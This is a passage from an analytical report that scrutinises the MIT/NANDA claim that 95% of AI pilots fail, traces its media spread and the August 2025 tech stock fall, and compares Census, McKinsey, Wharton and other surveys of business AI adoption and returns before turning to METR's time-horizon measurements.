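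Even the 25% is a share of organizations, not pilots, so a company that ran five pilots and kept one tool would count as a success. The interviewers asked each organization how many pilots it had launched since January 2024 and how many were now in use at scale. The answers would have given a real failure rate for pilots, but the report does not include them.

Both percentages are also very imprecise. Challapally and colleagues wrote that the figures in the chart came from individual interviews and that sample sizes varied. If all 52 organizations are included, 5% is two or three of them, as Wiblin pointed out. If three organizations in a random sample of 52 had succeeded, the confidence interval would run from about 1% to 16%. Only about ten of the 52 would have run a pilot, and three successes out of ten give an interval from about 7% to 65%. So the 25% describes the chart better than the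 95% does, but it's far too uncertain to show that pilots were going well.

### "Zero return" and "not implemented"

Even if the 5% figure were exact, it would not mean that the other 95% got nothing from AI, because the chart measures success rather than returns. The report defines a successful task-specific tool as one that users or executives described as "causing a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L impact".

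A tool that makes staff much more productive meets this definition, even if it has no visible effect on profit, but a tool that only saves a little money or covers its own cost does not. The benefit has to be large, but the only evidence required is somebody saying that it exists. The developers in METR's first trial would have said that AI was helping them, even though they were working more slowly with it.

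An appendix defines success differently, as use beyond the pilot stage with measurable performance targets. The researchers say they measured returns six months after each pilot. Since they finished their research in June 2025, no pilot that ended after December 2024 could have had six months of results. They also found that large companies took nine months or longer to go from a pilot to full implementation. A large company that began a pilot in October 2024 would normally still have been working toward full implementation when the research ended, and it's unclear how the team counted such cases.

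General chatbots are a bigger problem for the "zero return" claim. According to the chart, 40% of organizations had successfully implemented one, so the claim that 95% got no return can be true only if almost none of these organizations benefited financially. Challapally and colleagues thought chatbots mainly raised individual productivity and did little for profits. Wiblin found this implausible, because a competent company should be able to make money from more productive staff, just as a delivery firm should gain from faster vans.

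That conclusion is premature, since time saved by individuals can be lost before it affects a company's accounts. Danish chatbot users saved 2.8% of their working hours, with no detectable effect on pay or employment. But a company can also benefit in ways that are hard to find in its accounts. A procurement executive at a drug company told the researchers that a tool might help its scientists get equipment sooner, and asked how to put a figure on that for the chief executive.

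The interviewers' questionnaire asked whether the organization had "observed measurable ROI from any GenAI deployment" (ROI is return on investment), but the report doesn't include the answers. If 95% had answered no, that would have been the obvious number to publish. Werbach (2025), in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, said that the missing answers made him deeply suspicious.

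### Limits and contradictions in the report

Challapally and colleagues acknowledged many weaknesses. They wrote that:

- their sample might not represent all kinds of companies or all regions;
- organizations willing to discuss their problems with AI might differ from those that declined;
- organizations defined success differently, which made comparisons difficult;
- other changes in a business, or in the economy, made returns hard to attribute to AI;
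- six months might be too short to judge complex systems, so they might have understated the success rate.

These are serious limits, and the first sentence of the executive summary omits all of them. The authors also wrote that they calculated confidence intervals "where applicable", but they printed none.

Several of the report's figures conflict with one another:

| Subject | In one place | In another |
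|---|---|---|
| What the 5% is a share of | Organizations | Pilots, custom tools or large enterprises |
| Share of AI budgets going to sales and marketing | About 70% | About 50% |
| Sectors with real structural change | 2 of 8 | 2 of 9 |
| Regular use of chatbots for work | Workers at over 90% of companies | 90% of employees |

The researchers got both budget figures by asking executives to divide an imaginary $100 among different parts of their business, so the figures show priorities at best, not actual spending. The two statements about chatbot use are also very different, since the first would be true if only one worker at each company used a chatbot, while the second requires nearly everyone to use one.

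Challapally and colleagues also wrote that tools from outside vendors reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools that companies built themselves about 33%. These rates are hard to reconcile with only 5% of custom tools reaching deployment, since even the less successful group did so about a third of the time. The 67% covers only vendor tools that learn and that the vendor had customized, so other vendor tools may have done worse. But internal projects were far more common in the sample, which should put the overall rate near a third.

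A table in the report presents almost the same two numbers as shares of all deployments rather than as success rates, which would mean that two thirds of the tools in use came from vendors. The authors then admit that they lacked precise data on how many projects of each kind companies had started, and success rates can't be calculated from the shares without those totals.

Some criticism of the report's data was mistaken. One chart scores industries on disruption from AI, using signs such as changes in market share and new business models. The text explains this, but the chart's scale is unlabeled. Raynovich objected to the chart and took the zero for energy and materials to mean that AI had produced no gains there. But an energy company could save a lot of money with AI while its industry scored zero.

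### What the headlines left out

The report describes workers using AI constantly, although the headlines suggested that it was not useful at work. Only 40% of companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, but workers at over 90% of companies regularly used personal accounts for their jobs, often without permission. Challapally and colleagues called this the "shadow AI economy" and wrote that it often gave a better return than official projects. They did not explain how they measured that return, and the claim is difficult to reconcile with a return of zero for 95% of organizations.

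One corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a tool for analyzing contracts. She still used ChatGPT for drafting, because she could keep refining its answers, while the specialized tool gave rigid summaries. The tool's vendor claimed that both used the same underlying technology. But she did not trust ChatGPT with important contracts, because it did not retain her clients' preferences and repeated mistakes she had already corrected.

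Other users made a similar distinction. Seventy percent would rather give quick jobs such as emails and summaries to AI than to a junior colleague, but 90 percent preferred the colleague for complex projects lasting weeks.

The authors concluded from this that the main obstacle was a "learning gap", meaning that most AI tools did not remember feedback, adapt to a company's way of working or fit into its existing systems. They thought neither model quality nor regulation was to blame. The press sometimes changed this diagnosis. Kahn, for example, described the learning gap as people and organizations not understanding how to use AI, which puts the fault with the customer instead of the product.

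The report's survey gives only partial support to either version. When the team asked executives and users how often various obstacles came up, the most common was unwillingness to adopt new tools, and the second was concern about the quality of AI output. The team discounted the second because the same people praised ChatGPT. If a company tool and ChatGPT use similar models, the difference in satisfaction probably comes from how the tool was built. That argument is reasonable, but confirming it would take more than a few interviews, and it doesn't explain why users rejected ChatGPT itself for difficult work. If an AI can't yet manage a project lasting weeks, the reason may be a lack of ability as well as a lack of memory.

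The press did report the advantage for outside vendors, but got its size wrong. Estrada and Kahn both wrote that internal projects succeeded one third as often as purchased tools, but the success rates were 33% and 67%, so internal projects succeeded about half as often. Challapally and colleagues warned that buying instead of building might not explain the difference, because companies that work with vendors may be better at choosing software or have stronger technical teams.

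The report also described companies that had clearly made money from AI. Some saved between $2 million and $10 million a year by ending contracts for outsourced customer service and document processing. Others cut spending on outside creative agencies by 30%. The savings came mostly from paying other firms less rather than dismissing staff. These are selected examples, and the report did not count how many companies achieved such savings, so they do not support the broader claim that back-office uses of AI bring the best returns.

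### Critics, defenders and NANDA's interests

Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, published the most influential early critique on LinkedIn in the week the story spread. He had read the report several times and could not find where the 95% came from. He objected especially to a note calling the figures "directionally accurate". That phrase might suit a claim that most organizations were struggling, but 95% with zero return is a specific figure. Werbach called on NANDA to release its data or retract the report.

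He thought there were good reasons to doubt that returns on AI justified the huge investment, and he did not conclude that companies were doing well with it. He guessed that the authors had done their best but had not appreciated academic standards of evidence.

Others suspected a commercial motive, and Raynovich wondered whether the report was "stealth guerrilla marketing". It recommends AI agents with lasting memory to close the learning gap, and says that frameworks "like NANDA and MCP" will determine which vendors can help. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is Anthropic's standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, and NANDA builds on it. The report also warns that companies have perhaps 18 months before their choice of vendor becomes very hard to reverse.

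Wiblin noted that all four authors were working on AI agents or trying to sell them, and that the report did not disclose this as a conflict of interest. Its acknowledgments do list Project NANDA as a collaborator, and the report explains what NANDA builds, so a careful reader could find the connection. Wiblin accepted that the authors probably believed their product would help. The description of his podcast episode contains a stronger accusation, that they were "torturing the results".

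An interest in the outcome is a reason to check the figures more closely, but it isn't evidence that anyone distorted them on purpose. Kahn, who also raised the possible incentive, saw no sign that NANDA had skewed its results. The error over the 95% could be carelessness, and it did not obviously help the authors, whose research included companies successfully using AI agents. Given their interests, the recommendation is the hardest part to trust, because the report offers little evidence that agents with memory did better in practice.

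Raynovich's research firm, Futuriom, had also collected more than 130 cases in which companies described gains from AI, including a tool at the drug maker Novo Nordisk that cut the time some documents took from weeks to minutes. He argued that 95% of companies could not be failing if so many large ones were succeeding. But he admitted that his firm looks for successes. Many thousands of companies use AI, so 130 successes are compatible with almost any failure rate.

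The report had some defenders. Kahn thought its result was broadly in line with earlier surveys of abandoned pilots, which had not worried investors. In the AI Realist newsletter, msukhareva called the method "sound but with significant limitations", but agreed that the report was framed to serve NANDA's agenda. In *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure Are Completely Wrong About Enterprise AI*, Penn (2025) accepted the data but thought people had misread them. He considered the speeds in the report extremely fast for business software, with the best mid-sized companies going from pilot to full use in about 90 days.

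The authors said little in response to the criticism. Challapally had spoken to Estrada for the original story, before it began, and told her that companies were often hesitant to share their failure rates, which is another reason to distrust an exact figure. Werbach asked NANDA for the report through its website and got no reply. Raskar and Chari did not answer detailed questions about the method later that year. *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up* (Zava, September 2026) tried again to reconstruct the number and could not.

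The report is therefore fairly good evidence that by early 2025 many companies had tried chatbots but few had put specialized AI tools into regular use. It offers almost no evidence about the share of companies that made or lost money on AI. Even a sound estimate of that share would have described the use of models from 2024 and early 2025, so it would have been limited evidence about how soon transformative AI might arrive.

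### How the story spread

Estrada's story appeared on Monday 18 August 2025, when few people could check it against the report. The link to the report led to an online form with questions about the reader's personal details and, according to Wiblin, their plans for using the "agentic web", a future internet on which AI agents deal with one another. Sanders recalls that academics such as Ethan Mollick of Wharton were still asking for a copy days later.

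The claim changed as it spread. The report's summary said that organizations were getting zero return, while Estrada's headline said that pilots were failing. Her article said that about 5% of pilots achieved "rapid revenue acceleration", though a tool can meet either of the report's definitions of success without raising revenue. Sanders lists later headlines, including one in Forbes that 95% of enterprise AI fails and one in Axios that 95% of companies got zero returns. MIT's name probably helped the claim spread. Wiblin admitted that he too had called it "the MIT study" and had pictured a peer-reviewed paper from a business school.

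### The fall in share prices

On 19 August, the day after Estrada's story, shares in AI companies fell sharply. *Just don't call it an AI bubble* (Nusca, 2025) reported that the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, lost 1.4%, its largest fall in three weeks. The chipmaker Nvidia fell 3.5%, Oracle 5.9% and the data-analysis company Palantir 9.4%.

The losses spread to other countries. Nolan (2025) reported in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI* that shares in the chipmaker TSMC fell 4.2% and shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investor in AI, fell more than 7%. European chip companies fell less, mostly by 0.6% to 1.8%, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

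Traders blamed the report for part of the fall in US tech stocks, according to a Financial Times passage in Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks Hit By Concerns Over Future of AI Boom* (2025). PYMNTS's *AI Bubble Worries 'Spooking' Tech Investors* reports that a trader close to a large technology fund told the newspaper the story was "spooking people".

But investors had several other reasons to sell that week. Sam Altman had told reporters a few days earlier that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI and that some would lose a lot of money. Jerome Powell, who chaired the US central bank, was about to give a speech. The Star's *Nasdaq drops for 2nd day as AI jitters rattle tech investors* (2025) quotes a strategist who thought traders were reducing their risk in case Powell did not promise an interest rate cut. Il Sole 24 Ore reported signs that investors were moving into companies that would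 gain more from lower rates.

Technology shares were also expensive, at about 30 times the profits investors expected over the next year, and August and September are often weak months for the stock market, as the Oman Observer noted. Palantir's share price had more than doubled since January, so many shareholders had profits to take. Bets against the stock had risen sharply during the year, according to North Shore News, and the news aggregator Particle.news mentions a new warning from the investment firm Citron Research that the shares were overpriced.

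The timing also suggests that the report was not the only cause. CNBC's *Tech sell-off?* (2025) reported that by Wednesday 20 August Palantir had fallen for six trading days in a row, so its decline began on 13 August, five days before Estrada's story. The S&P 500 had been falling since 15 August. The largest losses came the day after the story, which fits the traders' accounts, but so much else was happening that nobody can say how much of the fall the report caused. Kahn thought nervous investors had been looking for reasons to sell and had read only the headlines.

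The fall was also brief. On Wednesday morning Nvidia was down by as much as 3.9% and the S&P 500 by 1.1%, but the S&P 500 finished only 0.2% lower, the Marshall Independent reported in *Wall Street steadies after Nvidia, Palantir and other AI stars trim their losses* (2025). The Nasdaq 100, which tracks large companies listed on Nasdaq, ended August down 0.16%, according to Fortune (2025).

The statistic lasted much longer. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) cited an October 2025 Wharton survey that found about three quarters of companies were already getting a positive return on generative AI. Yet in November 2026, *Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time* (Blake, 2026) still presented the 95% as an MIT finding about company pilots.

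## Surveys of AI use and returns in firms

Three weeks after the MIT report made headlines, journalists found more bad news about AI in official statistics. On 7 September 2025, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, published a chart in which AI use at large American companies was falling. Unlike the MIT figures, his data could be checked by anyone, because they came from a public US Census Bureau survey.

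### How the Census Bureau measures AI use

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers most US nonfarm businesses with employees. The U.S. Census Bureau selects about 1.2 million businesses each year and divides them into six panels, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). Every two weeks it contacts one panel of about 200,000, so each business gets the questions once every 12 weeks.

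The survey is voluntary, and about nine in ten businesses do not respond. In late 2025 the Bureau received about 20,000 responses to each survey, according to the Federal Reserve analysis *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). The Bureau gives extra weight to the kinds of business, by state, industry and size, that respond less often. This weighting cannot correct for differences in response rates among businesses of the same kind. If restaurants that use AI are more willing to fill in an online survey than restaurants that do not, the estimate of AI use will be too high.

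In September 2023, the Bureau began asking whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples, and businesses could answer yes, no or do not know. The Bureau kept the wording narrow to measure substantial use of AI rather than simple tasks such as drafting emails. A dental practice that used ChatGPT only to write a job advertisement could correctly answer no.

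The economist Tabarrok (2026) recounts in *AI and Employment* that the share of businesses reporting AI use rose from an initial 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025.

### The dip at large companies

Apollo's *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies* plots AI adoption by firm size. It shows that the rate among firms with more than 250 employees, the highest of any group, had started to fall. Tom's Hardware's *AI adoption rate is declining among large companies* reports that this rate fell from roughly 13.5% in June to about 12% at the end of August.

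Arpit Gupta, a finance professor at New York University, responded to the decline by writing that "trillions in AI cap ex should probably be reconsidered", referring to spending on data centers and other equipment. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* quoted him but called the decline small and perhaps temporary. Gizmodo's *AI Use at Large Companies Is in Decline, Census Bureau Says* linked the decline to the MIT report and to talk of a bubble.

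Fortune (2025) wrote that adoption at large firms had risen from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.2% in the second quarter of 2025. Those appear to be the rates for firms of all sizes, since Slok's chart showed large firms well above 9.2% by then.

Each point on the chart is a moving average of six surveys:

$$A_t = \frac{r_t + r_{t-1} + r_{t-2} + r_{t-3} + r_{t-4} + r_{t-5}}{6}$$

Here $r_t$ is the share of large firms that answered yes in survey $t$, and $r_{t-1}$ is the share in the previous survey. Six surveys take 12 weeks, so each average includes every panel once. Averaging removes much of the random variation between surveys, but one unusual survey affects the line for the next 12 weeks. Voronoi, a site that publishes data charts, reported that 9% of large firms said yes in a single survey in August. If the five surveys before it had each found 13%, that one result would have lowered the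 average by about 0.7 percentage points, to 12.3%, which is about half of the reported fall.

The survey also includes few large firms. Allen calculates that firms with at least 250 employees supplied 2.2% of responses in late 2025, or about 440 per survey. If the true rate is 13%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for a single survey of 440 firms, about 0.65 points for an average of six surveys, and about 0.9 points for the difference between two such averages with no surveys in common. A fall of 1.5 points is therefore about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold for significance. This rough calculation treats the responses as a simple random sample, and the Bureau's weighting probably adds some uncertainty.

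Chance is an even more plausible explanation because the dip was singled out for its size. Gizmodo mentions that it was the largest fall since the question was first asked in 2023. The chart has seven lines, each covering nearly two years, and the largest fall among so many will often look impressive even if nothing has changed.

The Bureau also replaced its entire sample on 14 July 2025, in the middle of the dip, so the average for late August combined answers from the old and new samples. The Bureau's adjustment for size puts all firms with 20 or more employees in one category, so it would not fully correct for, say, fewer giant corporations among the large firms that replied. The average could then fall even if no company had stopped using AI.

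Large firms may still have cut back on AI. But across the survey as a whole, Allen found that the share of firms using AI rose by 68% in the year to September 2025, from about 5.7% to 9.6%, although growth slowed in the second quarter. A decline among large firms is compatible with this growth because firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9% of all firms. If their adoption rate falls by 1.5 percentage points, the national rate falls by little more than 0.01 points. However, those firms have more than half of all employees, so a real cutback would have affected the economy much more than the national adoption rate.

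### The new question of November 2025

On 17 November 2025 the Bureau began asking whether a business had used AI "in any of its business functions". In the first survey, 17.3% of businesses said they had, and the share was about 18% by the end of the year.

Interviews with businesses had revealed problems with the old question. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's explanation that some respondents did not think their business produced goods or services, so they thought the question did not apply. Others first answered no, then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. Ara Kharazian, who wrote the article, is the lead economist at Ramp, a company that handles business spending, and had argued for nearly a year that the official figures were too low.

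Nearly all of that autumn's jump, which almost doubled the reported adoption rate, must have come from the new wording. The old series had been growing by about a third of a percentage point a month, so two more months of growth would have added less than one point to September's 9.6%. Joining the two series would therefore greatly overstate the growth in adoption. The Bureau did not ask the same firms both questions at the same time, so nobody can measure the exact effect of the wording. A government shutdown had also stopped the survey for six weeks, and there are no data for the period just before the change.

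Multiplying the old figures by a fixed amount would not solve the problem either, because the jump differed greatly between industries. The rate rose 47% in professional services such as law and accounting, from about 23% to 33%, and 159% in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%. A factory that uses AI in its sales office but not on the production line would have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Kharazian talked to a Census economist who had opposed the change because the Bureau could no longer track adoption from 2023 onward.

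The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026. An executive order had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the Bureau now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI". Willison (2026) points out in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the new question includes a note that this was formerly called AI. The question also has new examples, including generative tools for marketing and coding, which might remind some respondents of uses they would otherwise forget.

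Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that collects the Bureau's results, includes the latest figures:

| Two weeks ending | Wording | Share of businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| 25 January 2026 | Same | 18.9% |
| 28 June 2026 | Same | 21.7% |
| 4 October 2026 | Same | 24.6% |
| 18 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% |
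| 1 November 2026 | Same | 25.0% |

The latest change of name seems to have made little difference. Adoption measured with the November 2025 wording rose by 7.3 percentage points in under a year, and much of the increase came after June.

Willison also rebuilt Slok's chart with data up to October 2026. The six-survey average for firms with at least 250 employees was about 30% in February 2026 and 40.7% in October, higher than for any other size of firm. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that between December and May, AI use increased among firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. The break in the series makes it impossible to say when the 2025 dip ended, but if large companies were losing interest that summer, the loss was temporary.

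### Counting firms or counting workers

A national rate of 18% gives a corner shop the same importance as a company with 100,000 employees. An employment-weighted rate instead counts each firm in proportion to its size:

$$\text{employment-weighted rate} = \frac{\text{employees at firms that use AI}}{\text{employees at all firms}}$$

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment, based on the Census survey for November 2025 to January 2026. The weighted rate counts firms with more employees more heavily. For example, if an economy had nine firms with 10 employees each and one with 410, and only the large firm used AI, the adoption rate would be 10% of firms but 82% when weighted by employment.

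The same calculation can give a rough figure for autumn 2026. The table combines Allen's figures for the size of American firms with the rates in Willison's chart.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | AI use, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | about 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

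The rates in the last column average about 23% when weighted by share of firms and about 34% when weighted by share of employment. The second figure is probably too low, because adoption also rises with size among firms with more than 250 employees.

An employment-weighted rate still doesn't show how many people use AI. If a bank with 50,000 employees uses it only to detect fraud, all 50,000 count toward the 34%. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. The most common functions were sales and marketing, business strategy, and IT.

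### What workers and executives said

Surveys that approached workers or executives in November 2025 found much higher rates of use. The Real-Time Population Survey, run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, collects 5,000 to 6,000 responses from the public every quarter. People who have a job answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and 41% said yes. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta put questions to 1,032 business executives in its Survey of Business Uncertainty. They reported on their firms' use of seven technologies, which included robotics, autonomous vehicles and image processing as well as language models. Allen compares the results:

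| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Businesses | AI in any business function, last two weeks | 18% of firms |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Generative AI for their job | 41% of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Text generation with language models | 54%, employment-weighted |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Any of seven AI technologies | 78%, employment-weighted |

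The share of workers who use AI (41%) can be much higher than the share of firms that do (18%) because most workers are employed by large firms, where AI is more common. Weighting by employment alone raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%. The survey questions also differ. An employee who asks ChatGPT to shorten an email uses generative AI for work, but the person answering for the firm may not count that as the business using AI, or may not know about it. In the last surveys of 2025, 10% to 11% of respondents told the Census Bureau they did not know whether their business used AI. Even if all of those businesses did, the share of firms using AI would have been only about 29%.

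The Census Bureau also asked firms about their workers. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks at 23% of firms, or 41% when firms are weighted by employment. This 41% is the share of people employed at a firm where somebody uses AI, while the 41% in the survey of individuals is the share of people who use it themselves. Both figures can be right only if practically everyone at those firms uses AI, which is unlikely.

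The gap remains even if the first figure includes only the 35% of workers who had used AI in the previous week. About 86% of the employees at those firms would still have to be users. Either the firms' answers miss a lot of use by employees, or the survey of individuals overcounts it. Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the difference between surveys, because the executives report such high rates. But executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form.

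The difference between the Census Bureau's figures and the executives' is harder to explain. Allen thinks firm size probably explains much of it, because 27% of the executives worked at firms with at least 250 employees, compared with 2% of the Census respondents. But size can't explain all of it. Before weighting, 69% of the executives said their firms used AI. Even if every large firm did, at least 58% of the smaller firms must have used it too. The Census Bureau found nothing close to that rate for firms of any size.

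The list of technologies may explain more, because a warehouse manager with a few robots might answer no to a general question about AI but tick "robotics" on a list. Executives may also feel pressure to say that their firms use AI, since investors and boards expect them to.

Many people who said they used AI used it only a little. In the survey of individuals, 12% of workers had used it every day in the previous week. Among the executives, 35% used it for up to an hour a week. The share of workers using AI rose by 9.7 percentage points in the year to November 2025, and it rose fastest in the last quarter of that year, just after the reports that AI adoption was declining.

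Ramp measures AI adoption by the share of its customers that pay for an AI product in a given month, instead of surveying them. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that this share was 46.6% in December 2025 and 55.9% in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, but the data cover only businesses that use Ramp, which may be quicker than others to buy new software. Payment data also miss free use, such as AI features that come with office software.

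### Profits in McKinsey's surveys

The consulting firm McKinsey surveys people worldwide each year about AI at their organizations. In *The state of AI in 2025* (2025), nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly used AI. This is far above any Census figure, partly because McKinsey's respondents work at much larger organizations. In the 2026 survey, 36% were at organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey also weights responses by each country's share of the world economy, so its results do not measure the share of all firms that use AI.

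McKinsey's surveys are some of the more direct evidence on AI's effect on profit and loss, because McKinsey asked respondents how much AI had contributed to EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes). The 2025 survey ran from 25 June to 29 July, and 1,753 of the respondents worked at organizations that used AI. PPC Land reported that 39% of respondents attributed some EBIT to AI, and that most of those attributed less than 5%.

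McKinsey repeated the survey between 4 May and 8 June 2026, with 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37% of respondents attributed any EBIT to AI, essentially unchanged from the previous survey. Over the year, the share who said their organizations were scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%. Among large organizations, the share scaling AI agents rose from 27% to 40%.

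The same people were much more positive about AI's effect on their own work. Among respondents who used AI at work, about 80% said it had made them more productive, and about half said it helped them make better decisions. They did not have to say by how much their productivity had risen, and such beliefs can be wrong, as METR's first trial showed. Even real gains may not increase a company's profits.

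About one in five respondents said that operating costs, such as payments for using models, had limited their organization's use of AI. An organization may therefore save staff time but spend much of the benefit on the tools. Some respondents who saw no effect on total EBIT still reported lower costs in particular departments, most often in supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing.

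McKinsey classed only 6% of respondents as AI high performers, the same share as in 2025. These respondents attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and said their organization had seen "significant" value from it. They were much more likely than others to have redesigned how work gets done and to have senior leaders who championed AI. McKinsey, which sells advice on redesigning work, presents these practices as lessons for other companies. But the group has only 92 people, and a survey can't show that the practices caused the profits. A well-run company may find it easier both to reorganize its work and to make money from AI.

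### Why Wharton found positive returns

*Accountable Acceleration* (Korst and Puntoni, 2025) reported a much better result from the same summer, with about three in four senior decision makers saying that their organization was already getting a positive return on its investment in generative AI. The consultancy GBK Collective ran the survey for the Wharton School between 26 June and 11 July 2025. It covered about 800 decision makers at US companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least 1,000 employees.

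The two surveys were in progress at the same time, so newer AI models cannot explain why one found 39% and the other about 75%. The main reason is probably that a return on investment and an effect on profit are different quantities:

$$\text{ROI} = \frac{\text{benefit} - \text{cost}}{\text{cost}} \qquad\qquad \text{share of EBIT} = \frac{\text{benefit} - \text{cost}}{\text{EBIT}}$$

Suppose a company with annual earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT) of $1 billion spends $2 million on AI and gets $3 million in benefits. Its return on the investment is 50%, but the $1 million gain is only 0.1% of EBIT. One of its managers could tell Wharton that the return was positive and tell McKinsey, in good faith, that AI had made no difference to profits. To count as a high performer, the company would need AI to contribute about $50 million.

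The Wharton respondents could also count benefits that don't appear in company accounts. 72% said their organizations formally tracked the return on AI, using measures that included workforce productivity and throughput as well as profit. A company that values each hour saved at the employee's wage can calculate a positive return even if its wage bill and sales don't change. The other 28% had no formal measurement, so some of the positive answers were probably based on impressions.

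The two surveys also questioned different people. Korst and Puntoni's respondents were decision-makers at large American companies, and 82% used generative AI at least weekly. McKinsey's ranged from chief executives to ordinary employees in many countries. Seniority seems to affect the answers, since 81% of vice presidents and more senior leaders in the Wharton survey reported positive returns, compared with 69% of middle managers. Senior leaders may have a better view of the whole company, or they may be judging projects they approved themselves.

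A third survey, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging than the other two. Its team, which includes economists at the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and the Atlanta Fed, questioned nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

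| Survey | Standard for success | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Wharton, 2025 | Positive return on generative AI | about 75% |
| McKinsey, 2025 | Any contribution to EBIT | 39% |
| McKinsey, 2026 | Any contribution to EBIT | 37% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, 2026 | Any effect on the firm's productivity over three years | about 10% |
| McKinsey, 2026 | At least 5% of EBIT, and "significant" value | 6% |

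The share of firms counted as successful therefore ranges from 6% to 75%, depending on the standard for success and who answers the survey. The last row is close to the MIT report's 5%, but the Wharton and McKinsey surveys found far more firms with at least some benefit.

Only about 10% of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw any effect of AI on productivity, while 37% of McKinsey's respondents saw one on profit. This is surprising because profit depends less directly on the work itself. Part of the reason is that Yotzov and colleagues included firms that didn't use AI, but even if every reported effect came from a firm that did, only about 14% of those firms would have seen one. The executives may also have ignored small effects. They used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and if their staff were similar, even a large speedup during those hours would be hard to notice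 in a whole firm's productivity. The small time savings that Danish workers reported are consistent with this.

All these results are respondents' own judgments, without a comparison group. They are still useful for comparing years when the question stays the same. For example, the share of McKinsey's respondents who reported a profit from AI did not grow between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

The executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees instead expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%. Such predictions have a mixed record. Businesses have become good at predicting whether they will use AI. TechInformed reports that in late 2025 just over 20% told the Census Bureau they expected to use it within six months, and just over 21% were using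 it in the second quarter of 2026. Predicting its effects has been harder. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce within a year, but in the 2026 survey only 14% said that it had.

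## What weak productivity gains imply about imminent transformative AI

People who doubt that transformative AI is near have used results like these to argue that AI may be less capable than its test scores suggest, that firms may take a long time to adopt it, that it may not yet be speeding up its own development, and that people at AI companies may exaggerate how much it helps them. One of these arguments can hold even if another fails. For example, firms could be slow to adopt an AI that is as capable as its scores suggest.

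### Test scores and real ability

Becker and colleagues wrote that the slowdown was "some evidence" that AI is less capable in real use than common benchmarks suggest. Witkin went much further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR's time horizons, which many forecasts rely on, are almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace skilled workers.

Some of his objections concern the tasks. METR rated how closely the tasks resemble messy real work, in which mistakes can have serious consequences and circumstances change. No model had succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. About a third of the tasks in METR's main collection have public solutions, which models may have memorized.

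Witkin also objected to how METR timed people. It had only about three successful attempts per task, found people mainly through its staff's contacts, and paid them by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest. In recordings of short tasks, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. He concluded that METR's task times, and therefore its horizons, are too long.

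Defenders of the graph reply that the trend matters more than the level, since even a tenfold error would shift its dates by only about two years. Witkin answers that the errors probably vary with task length, because expertise may save much more time on long tasks than on short ones.

Suppose an expert needs half an hour for a task that METR times at one hour, and four hours for a task that METR times at 16. When the measured horizon rises from one hour to 16, it doubles four times, but the horizon in expert time doubles only three times, from half an hour to four hours. A measured doubling time of 207 days would then be 276 days in expert time, and growth would still be exponential. Progress in expert time would stop only if the experts' advantage kept growing as fast as the tasks did.

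The measured horizon has also kept rising. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model. Eleven months earlier, the best public model had a horizon of about one hour. The new estimate is very rough. Its confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, and Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to 8 or 20. But even the low end of five hours would mean more than two doublings in under a year.

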